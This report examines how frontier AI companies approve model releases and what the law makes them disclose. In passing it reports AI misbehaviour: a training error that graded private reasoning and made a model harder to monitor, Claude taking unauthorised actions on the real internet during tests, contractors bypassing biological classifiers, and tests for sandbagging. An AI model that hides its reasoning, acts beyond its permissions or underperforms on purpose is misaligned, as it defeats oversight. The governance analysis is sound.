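After finding the gap, Anthropic used one of its models to search every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the tests. They found a handful with possible harmful uses but no clear misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. That conclusion seems right, though it depends partly on the model having flagged the right conversations.

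Every release that relied on these classifiers during those 11 months had the same hidden weakness. The reviewers had evidence that the safeguards worked where Anthropic tested them, but apparently nobody had checked that they were switched on everywhere. Anthropic acknowledged that its February report had not considered the contractor platforms, and raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low. It also thought the discovery made similar problems more likely, which is a good reason to discount its other assurances a little.

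In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers, so the release was less restricted than the people who approved it believed. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

#### Other evidence the reviewers lacked

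Several of the other failures affected the evidence that reviewers rely on. Anthropic's training process had accidentally graded some models on their private reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. This happened in an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic believed the error had made that model substantially harder to monitor. More than once, the company thought it had almost eliminated the problem and then found more of it.

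Mowshowitz reports that filters meant to keep certain harmful examples out of the training data were misconfigured for several generations of models. Anthropic discovered this only after the period the August report covered, while investigating a recent model's odd behaviour. Its reviewers had assumed that the filters worked, much as they had assumed that the classifiers were running.

The February sign-off of Opus 4.6 had another gap. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had reached the real internet during cybersecurity tests and taken actions there. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, pressed the company in a follow-up letter on whether there were others. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff found a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and had happened in January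 2026, before the sign-off.

The people who signed off on Opus 4.6 a month after that incident evidently did not know about it. An early version can behave differently from the final model, so the incident does not prove their conclusion was wrong. But it was directly relevant to whether the model might take unauthorised actions. Anthropic found it only because outsiders had asked to see the transcripts, and then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

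#### An argument over one word

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because recent incidents had made it less certain. Claude wrote in its review of the assessment that this decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

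This is one of the few public signs of disagreement before a sign-off at Anthropic, and the more cautious side won. Claude took only 24 minutes, but the claim is fairly credible because Claude had access to internal documents and Slack channels, and because Anthropic published it. The company also accepted Claude's criticism that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. It said a more detailed answer would have been worthwhile with more time, which suggests the publication date mattered more than getting the report right.

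The rating is hard to interpret. Anthropic had already described alignment risk as "low" in the June system card, so it isn't clear how much changed in August. Mowshowitz pointed out that "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definition. Without one, senior staff can argue for days over which rating to use without agreeing on what would follow from it.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) had not requested an outside review of this report. It would have had a strong case for requesting one of the biological weapons section, where the company had just corrected its previous rating. METR's later review did not cover that section.

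### The delays of autumn 2026

By early September, Anthropic had paused some training after the unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave safety and security work to researchers who normally train new models. Each team had to meet set security criteria before going back to its old job. Such criteria make it harder for managers to end a pause out of impatience, although somebody still has to decide whether a team has met them.

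On 30 November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a larger delay. Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no specific incident had prompted the delay. Amodei also announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models until the company's misuse filters improved, and a trial rule that staff would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

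The training delay is better evidence of restraint than a cancelled release would be, because it came before Anthropic had a dangerous model to worry about. Anthropic also gave up a lot by delaying. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic had listed on the stock market only 11 days before the announcement. However, Amodei had another reason to publicise the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed new legislation and presented the company's voluntary steps as proof that Anthropic believed in the principles behind the proposal.

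It is not clear who made the decision. Amodei wrote only that "we recently decided" to require a higher standard, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The RSO approves relevant development decisions, so the RSO was probably involved. The board very likely knew about such a costly delay, but there is no public evidence that the board or the LTBT voted on it or asked for it.

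They may not have needed to, since Amodei could have ordered the delay himself even if every reviewer had been willing to continue. The decision to resume in January will be a better test of the RSO's role, because somebody will have to judge whether the model's security and alignment meet the higher standard while competitors keep training theirs.

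## How do Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI approve releases?

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta each identify who approves a new model only by the name of a forum or a job title. xAI says only that it must find a model's risks acceptable before release. All four publish less about their decisions than OpenAI and Anthropic do, and it is hard to find a case where a reviewer at any of them rejected a model.

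| Company | Who approves | Who that is | Can they refuse? | Who outside management sees the decision | Known decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Launch Review forum | Members not named | Yes, on paper | Unclear | Gemini 2.5 Pro released before its model card; Gemini 4 Argon released in stages |
| Microsoft | "Executive Officers" or their delegates | Not named | Yes | Board and internal audit oversee the process | None found |
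| Meta | Chief AI Officer, or possibly the Director of Alignment and Risk | Two job titles | Yes | Board has general oversight | Muse Spark released |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | The company can, but nobody is named | Not stated | Grok 4 released before its model card |

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is the Google division that develops the Gemini models. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the Launch Review forum "approves model releases". Google separately reviews the products it builds on those models, so a Gemini model used in several products should go through several reviews. Google describes the forum in one sentence, which doesn't cover who sits on it, who chairs it or how it decides.

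The same report describes an AGI Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) Like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the council includes directors, but its job is to advise on long-term opportunities and risks, and there is no indication that it sees individual releases.

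Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) contains the rules that reviewers apply. Google tests a new frontier model before its first external deployment to see how close it is to a Critical Capability Level, at which the model could contribute to severe harm. The April version added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. If a model reaches either kind of level, staff add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. For the critical levels, they must also write a safety case. Google can then release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable.

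That function can therefore refuse, at least on paper. It may well be the Launch Review forum, but Google doesn't say so in the framework. The framework requires this decision only for models that reach one of the levels. If a model tests below all of them, Google deems its risk acceptable without further judgement, so a lot depends on the staff who interpret the tests.

Reviewers also have considerable discretion. They can let a small group of trusted testers use a model before the full assessment, if they accept the risk. They can also take into account that a rival's public model is just as capable and less well protected. OpenAI and Anthropic allow something similar. Google is stricter about some internal uses. Once a model reaches one of the levels for AI research or misalignment, staff need the same approval to use it for high-risk work, such as automating AI research, as to release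 it.

Google describes its governance in one paragraph. It says responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but doesn't set out what they are. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, says the update improves the framework overall but calls the governance description thin. It also objects that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

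In August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive during a restructuring that followed model delays and prominent departures (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, closer to the company's lobbyists. Some people inside Google worried that this would make the team less independent and less able to spot risks in new models.

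Moving safety reviewers away from the people who build the models has some merit. But a lobbying department has its own reasons to want reassuring findings, and a team further from the developers may hear about problems later. It is unclear whether the 90 people had any part in the Launch Review forum's decisions.

#### The missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that the card was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published the card. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google had promised to disclose what its models could do, where they fell short, and how it had assessed their risks.

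When the card did appear, an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome", and Google said it would publish a fuller report only "once per model family", according to Fortune. Google wrote in the May version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that this report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. People outside the company were already using the model, as they were in Microsoft's test in India, though Google could argue that a preview isn't yet a full release.

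That August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust", Fortune (2025) reported. They objected to the delay, the lack of detail about outside testing, and Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its Seoul commitments.

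The lawmakers had the stronger argument, because a promise to inform the public is worth much less if the information arrives weeks after the product. The episode is weaker evidence about the review itself, because Google's reviewers may have had complete test results in March and not published them. The only evidence that they had the results is a statement by a spokesperson, who didn't say what the reviewers saw or who they were.

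Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3. It published a model card and safety results with the public release, as Mowshowitz noted in November 2025. It also gave the AI Security Institute early access, obtained assessments from independent testers such as Apollo Research, and published a report on why it considered the model safe to deploy.

#### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's most informative recent release decision is about Gemini 4 Argon. The company gave the model to cybersecurity defenders first, according to *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 30 September 2026). Google later published its own account of its approach, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 13 October 2026).

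The accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is much fuller than the card that caused the trouble in 2025. It has sections on independent testing, on a trusted access scheme called the Fairwind Program, and on whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed in them. The last section matters a great deal to reviewers because a model that deliberately underperforms could score below a threshold it would otherwise reach.

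The head start for defenders is a condition on the release, and it suggests that someone at Google weighed the model's ability to attack computers against its usefulness in protecting them. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar with Astra and Mythos Preview. It isn't clear whether the Launch Review forum asked for the staged release or the product team proposed it.

The current model card for Argon also postdates the news that defenders would get the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates it 13 October, about two weeks after that news. That is the date of the last update, so Google may have published an earlier version on time.

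### Microsoft

Microsoft develops its own models and also uses OpenAI's. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, updated in February 2026, contains the rules for its most capable models. OpenAI's legal compliance document has the same title.

Microsoft first runs general tests of skills such as reasoning and software engineering, because a model that does well on these is more likely to be dangerous. It runs them during training, at two later stages of development and before deployment. If a model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft then assesses it in more depth and gives it a rating of low, medium, high or critical for each danger. Microsoft can release a model rated high or critical only if safeguards bring the rating down to medium or low.

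Staff then send their results and a recommendation to the "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates, who make the final decision. The recommendation must show that the safeguards are adequate, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the model can be deployed securely.

Microsoft's officers must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out everything the model can do. This rule is useful because most frameworks tell approvers to consider only the results of testing. There is no public evidence of how the officers apply it.

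Microsoft doesn't name these officers. Natasha Crampton, its Chief Responsible AI Officer, who wrote a foreword to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), is an obvious candidate, but the framework mentions her office only as the reviewer of changes to the text. Because the framework also refers to "delegates", somebody fairly junior could in practice make the decision.

Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. The framework is subject to independent internal audit and oversight by Microsoft's board, but Microsoft does not require anyone to show the directors a particular decision. The company is still working out how much risk to accept for loss of control and harmful manipulation, so the officers have no written threshold for two of the five dangers they are supposed to consider.

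#### Models from other companies

Microsoft applies this framework to another company's model only if Microsoft changes the model substantially, which it defines as fine-tuning with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the original computing power, so this threshold is very high. A product like the first Bing chatbot would probably fall outside the framework.

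Such a product would still have to go through Microsoft's general responsible AI programme. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, Microsoft describes "a central pre-release oversight process" that checks whether staff have dealt with the risks. *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the company has also reworked its internal standard around the different layers of AI technology, including models, platform services and applications. This makes sense because Microsoft sells other developers' models, and a safe model can still become part of an unsafe product.

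Microsoft does not mention the joint Deployment Safety Board in its framework, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's models still need joint approval. A general search found no deployment decisions made under the framework.

### Meta

Meta is the most specific of the four about who decides, but its rules are not quite consistent. In one passage, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* allows the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director of Alignment and Risk to approve a model, ask for more tests or demand better safeguards. In another, it requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment.

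The difference matters because the Chief AI Officer supervises the director. If either can approve a release, the Chief AI Officer could do so over the director's objections. If only the Chief AI Officer can approve, the director is an adviser, rather like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Under either reading, the director can't veto the Chief AI Officer's decision. Meta could have avoided this by writing "and" instead of "or", as it did for the earlier step in which the two assign a model's risk level.

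The framework gives the approvers' titles but not their names. The main approver is probably Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, who "drives AI decisions at Meta", according to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*. He joined Meta to head a new team working on artificial general intelligence, after it invested more than $14 billion in Scale AI in 2025. If so, he is responsible for both building the models and deciding whether they are safe enough to release. Anthropic's chief executive has the same two roles, but cannot approve a release alone.

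Meta rates a model's risk as critical, high, or moderate and below before adding safeguards. It can release a model in the top two categories only once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. Research and product teams review the remaining risk first, with a wider group of reviewers "as needed". An internal governance team checks on risk management from time to time. The board of directors oversees compliance in general, but, as at Microsoft, nothing requires the directors to see a particular release.

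Unlike other companies, Meta requires a preliminary safety assessment before it tests a new model on a small share of its users, if the model is likely to be more dangerous than those it has already deployed. A similar rule would have required an assessment before Microsoft's test in India. Meta publishes its report on the model only at the wider release, so the first users have to trust that Meta made the assessment.

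#### The standing of safety staff at Meta

Meta does not state the size of its safety staff in the framework. It promises that the Chief AI Officer will give the director enough people, money and computing power for state-of-the-art work. This promise is sensible, but it leaves the Chief AI Officer in control of the director's budget while the director assesses that officer's models.

Complaints have a similar problem. Meta is developing a procedure that lets employees report breaches of the framework anonymously and protects them from retaliation. But every report ultimately goes to the Chief AI Officer, the director and the internal governance team, so an employee who thinks the Chief AI Officer wrongly approved a model would be complaining partly to that officer.

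#### Muse Spark

The clearest documented decision at Meta is the release of Muse Spark in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said it had evaluated the model extensively under its updated framework and that the model refused 98% of requests related to biological weapons on one test. Meta also found no sign that Muse Spark was autonomous enough to pose a risk of loss of control, according to allmind.ai's summary of *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*.

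Meta announced the updated framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), on the day it unveiled Muse Spark. Staff had presumably worked with a draft for some time, but outsiders could not read the rules before Meta applied them, and Meta could have adjusted the text after seeing how Muse Spark performed. The next release will be a better test because the rules are now public.

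MediaPost also mentions a *New York Times* report that Meta had delayed a model code-named Avocado, which it had planned to release in March. The delay is weak evidence of a safety review, since companies often delay models for commercial or technical reasons.

### xAI

xAI develops the Grok models. Under the framework that xAI (2026) put into force on 30 June, the company must find a model's risks acceptable before releasing it to the public. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", but xAI doesn't say whose judgement it is. It names no committee or officer, and it doesn't mention the board.

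xAI's framework provides for "risk owners", who are responsible for reducing particular risks and watching for incidents. They might object to a release, but xAI gives them no stated power to stop one. The two-sentence governance section refers mainly to legal compliance. xAI must carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year and may run smaller ones in between, for instance when it updates a model. An updated Grok could therefore reach the public after a fairly light check.

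#### Grok 4

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. The company said it had evaluated the model internally but gave no details, according to Fortune (2025). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August.

This lapse was similar to Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but xAI had given outsiders even less information. Its reporting has since become more orderly. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reports tests for malicious use and loss of control, and assesses whether the model could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. These are reasonable things to test, but the results do not show that anyone had the authority to act on them.

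#### Who does safety work at xAI?

The most worrying evidence about xAI comes from former staff. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," one former employee told The Verge, in an article reposted as *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, adding that the company had let its safety team go and that little or no safety review remained. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who had led research and safety, announced in February 2026 that he was leaving, as Nolan (2026) reported. Ba thanked Musk and gave no hint of a quarrel.

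According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, one source also said that Musk had pushed for a less restricted model because he regarded safety measures as censorship. MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026) reports that Musk replied that safety is everyone's job. Making engineers responsible for the safety of what they build has some merit, but a release review needs somebody whose job includes saying no, and making safety everyone's job doesn't identify that person.

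The former employees' account fits the company's structure, though they were anonymous and may have left on bad terms. The week Ba left, Musk reorganised xAI into four areas, covering the main chatbot, coding, images and video, and a project to imitate whole companies with AI. None is a safety division. Musk told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

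Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has made similar complaints under his own name. He alleges in a lawsuit that he repeatedly told his supervisors xAI was neglecting safety, and that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). His claims have not yet been tested, but xAI will have to answer them, and that could bring out internal records, as Musk's own suit did at OpenAI.

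It is unclear how many people now work on safety at xAI. All these accounts describe the company before it published the Grok 4.20 card and the June framework, so it may have since rebuilt its review process. It could also have produced both documents with very few people.

### How disclosure compares with OpenAI and Anthropic

All six companies test their frontier models for roughly the same catastrophic dangers, and all promise to add safeguards or hold a model back if the results are bad enough. All publish a safety document for their major models, though Google and xAI have published theirs late. Where a company says who approves a release, its own management normally decides, and the standard is usually a matter of judgement, such as whether the remaining risk is "acceptable".

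*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also found it unclear who had the final decision or a right of veto, and noted that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Meta has since named its approvers, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) still found that the updated frameworks sometimes lacked "clear decision authority". It rated Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed and its transparency as the best in the industry.

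The biggest difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic each give a body outside management (the SSC and the Long-Term Benefit Trust) at least some formal power over releases. Google, Microsoft and Meta mention their boards or directors only in general terms, and xAI does not mention its board at all. Directors at these four companies could presumably ask about a model, but no published rule ensures that they hear about a disputed one.

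Outsiders also know far more about particular decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic than at these four companies, though only partly because those two are more open. Much of what is known about OpenAI came from a lawsuit and from former directors. The public would be unlikely to know if Microsoft's reviewers had a much better or much worse record than OpenAI's.

Meta has promised that its public reports will describe the internal process that recommended each model for deployment and the reasons for the decision, which goes further than OpenAI's usual practice. Samadi, in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, found that Meta's documents for Muse Spark and Anthropic's for Claude 4 explain the path to release much more explicitly than OpenAI's did for GPT-4. Google spread its case for Gemini 3 Pro over three documents, which makes it harder to follow.

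Anthropic and OpenAI disclose the most about how they approve releases. Google and Meta come next, as they publish fairly detailed safety reports but say little about who reads them. Microsoft has clear written rules, but no decisions made under them are known. xAI discloses the least, since it has not said who decides.

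## What does the law require companies to reveal about these decisions?

The law lets outsiders read a company's approval procedure and a summary of its safety tests, but it does not entitle them to know who approved a particular model or what the reviewers discussed. The EU comes closest to requiring an account of the decision itself, but companies send that account to a regulator. The rest stays secret unless a company volunteers it or a lawsuit such as Musk's reveals it.

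| Rule | Applies from | What it covers on approval | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, published framework | 1 January 2026 | How the company reviews risks when deciding to deploy; governance practices | Public |
| SB 53, transparency report | 1 January 2026 | Summary of risk assessments and results | Public |
| SB 53, internal-use summaries and incident reports | 1 January 2026 | Risks of internal use; serious incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services |
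| RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Public and New York regulators |
| EU code, Model Report | 2 August 2025; enforceable a year later | Why the risk is acceptable and how the company decided to proceed | EU AI Office |
| US securities law | When a company registers shares | Accuracy of what the company chooses to state | Public |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework and comply with it, according to the bill summary on CalMatters.

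In its framework, a company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the governance practices that make sure staff follow the process. But the company designs that process itself, and it can leave the decision to one executive without naming that person. xAI names no committee or officer in its framework, and it isn't clear whether California would consider that enough.

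Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially changed frontier model. Large developers have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and state whether outside evaluators took part. The law firm ZwillGen says a system card can meet this duty. In 2025, Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and xAI did the same with Grok 4. Doing so now would probably break the law. Calling a model a preview would do little to avoid the requirement, because a model generally counts as deployed once a third party can use it. The law makes an exception when the main purpose of giving access is to develop or evaluate the model, and Microsoft might have tried to use this exception for its India test.

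Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The public can't obtain these documents through a records request. This restriction matters most for models that a company never releases, such as Anthropic's Model 2, because the company may never publish a transparency report on them.

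Companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later check what they took out.

#### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would very probably qualify, but a product engineer might not. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and once the employee makes an initial showing, the burden of proof moves to the company, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

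These protections do not cover talking to a journalist. The public might therefore never learn that an employee had reported a chief executive for skipping a safety review, even if the attorney general investigated.

Only the attorney general can sue under the law, seeking up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for these companies. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent.

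Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a way to start with transparency and gather evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is less favourable and calls the law "foundational but limited". Stanford's description seems right for release approvals, because outsiders can read the procedure but have few ways to check whether anyone followed it.

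#### Binding and voluntary frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep one document for legal compliance and another for their fuller safety policy. Anthropic's legal document is the Frontier Compliance Framework, while its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) "remains our voluntary safety policy", according to the company's *Voluntary Commitments*.

The Responsible Scaling Officer's powers come from Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic released a model without the officer's approval, it would break the policy but not necessarily California law. It could still be liable if it misled the public about the release, since SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

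Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that the compliance framework was weaker than the RSP and had no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei has a point, because companies would promise less if every promise could lead to a fine. But many readers will assume that the RSP is the binding policy because it is better known.

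### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model the company had rated High for cyberattacks. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards the *Preparedness Framework* requires at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

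OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model rated High for cyberattacks could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It did not claim to have applied the safeguards. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card published with the model.

OpenAI was also unsure how to measure independence. It had no definitive test, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. Calvin thought the framework was unambiguous.

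The critics seem to have been right about the wording, because the framework ties these safeguards to the High rating for cyberattacks. Even if OpenAI's reading was reasonable, the company should have explained it before the release. That would have been easy under SB 53, which lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. None of this shows that the model was dangerous. But OpenAI defended itself against an alleged breach of the law by citing its advisory group's judgement, which outsiders could not read.

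No outcome is publicly known. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, so the public may not be able to learn whether a case exists. The Midas Project complained again in September, this time about missing risk assessments. By then OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the law, so a new complaint about missing safeguards would probably depend on the wording of that document.

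### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so developers based in California will have to comply too.

According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law closely follows California's SB 53, with a few important differences. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety procedures, which will probably be the public's main source of information on deployment approvals. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

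The state's Department of Financial Services can also write and enforce detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might use this power to ask companies who approves their releases.

Congress could override both state laws. Anthropic drafted a federal bill, leaked in October 2026, that would have replaced significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

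### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has a safety and security chapter for the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI signed only that chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show some other way that it complies.

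Companies that follow the chapter must define who is responsible for severe risks "across all levels of the organisation", including who oversees risk management, who manages each risk, and who assures the board that the process works. Google uses almost the same phrase in its framework but gives no details. Those details are not public, though the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, may have them.

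Before putting a model on the market, a company normally has to send the AI Office a Model Report. In it, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and identify conditions under which that reasoning would fail. It must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision. This is the only one of these rules that directly requires an account of a particular release decision, though a company could probably satisfy it by describing the process without naming the people involved.

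Companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out sensitive material.

### What securities law adds

Anthropic filed the registration statement for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026. The company amended the statement before it took effect on 18 November and offered 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026).

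Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement misstates an important fact or is misleading because of an omission. They do not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive. The company, its directors, the officers who signed and the banks that sold the shares can be liable. Everyone except the company can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

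Damages under this rule cannot exceed the offering price, so the theoretical maximum for Anthropic is about $81 billion. Actual damages would almost certainly be far lower, and might be zero if the shares kept their value. Even so, this liability gives executives much more reason to check a sentence in this document than one in a blog post.

#### The approvers in Anthropic's filing

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) summarises the filing's short account of how Anthropic releases models. Before each release, the company's Frontier Red Team looks for abilities that could help cyberattackers. Anthropic then decides case by case, and may delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it. A safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee model safety and security.

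The filing seems to reveal little about the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), and Sharma had to turn to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to identify who makes the decision. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that it wasn't immediately clear from the prospectus who had the final say, and that Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, did not think he had seen any explicit rule requiring the board to decide on releases.

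Investors learned more about the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that the trust's founding agreement was not public as recently as 7 October. Anthropic has since filed the agreement with its registration statement, so outsiders can now read the terms. Ordinary shareholders will find it hard to enforce them, because an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before suing and keep that share until the case ends. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

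Some of these statements are much easier to disprove than others. A single model release without the Frontier Red Team's analysis would disprove Anthropic's claim about "each" release, but the claim that an assessment "may" lead to a delay would be true even if no assessment ever did.

Companies list dangers at length but describe approvals briefly, possibly because a warning protects them when something goes wrong, while a specific promise gives investors grounds to sue. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* counted more than 90 pages of risk disclosures in the filing.

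Still, securities law can lead companies to disclose facts relevant to a sign-off. For example, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Now that the company is publicly listed, it must also file regular reports.

### A worked case: GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, when SB 53 and the EU's rules both applied. An outsider can lawfully learn the following about its approval:

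| Question | What the public can learn | Who may know more |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the power to approve it? | The chief executive or a designee | OpenAI, which knows whether there was a designee |
| Who actually approved it? | Nothing, unless OpenAI chooses to say | The EU AI Office, if the Model Report names them |
| What did SAG recommend? | Nothing, unless OpenAI chooses to say | OpenAI staff, who can ask for a summary |
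| Did the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) see the evidence first? | Nothing, unless OpenAI chooses to say | The attorneys general of California and Delaware, through their agreements with OpenAI |
| What did the tests find? | A summary in the system card | The EU AI Office |
| Did outsiders evaluate it? | Whether they did, and to what extent | The evaluators |
| How risky was internal use before release? | Whatever OpenAI includes in the system card | California's Office of Emergency Services |
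| Did anyone object? | Nothing, unless a witness or a court reveals it | California's attorney general, if an employee complained |

The public can therefore learn a good deal about the evidence, including some unflattering results that OpenAI disclosed in the system card. But a reader can't tell whether the person who approved the model saw those results or asked about them.

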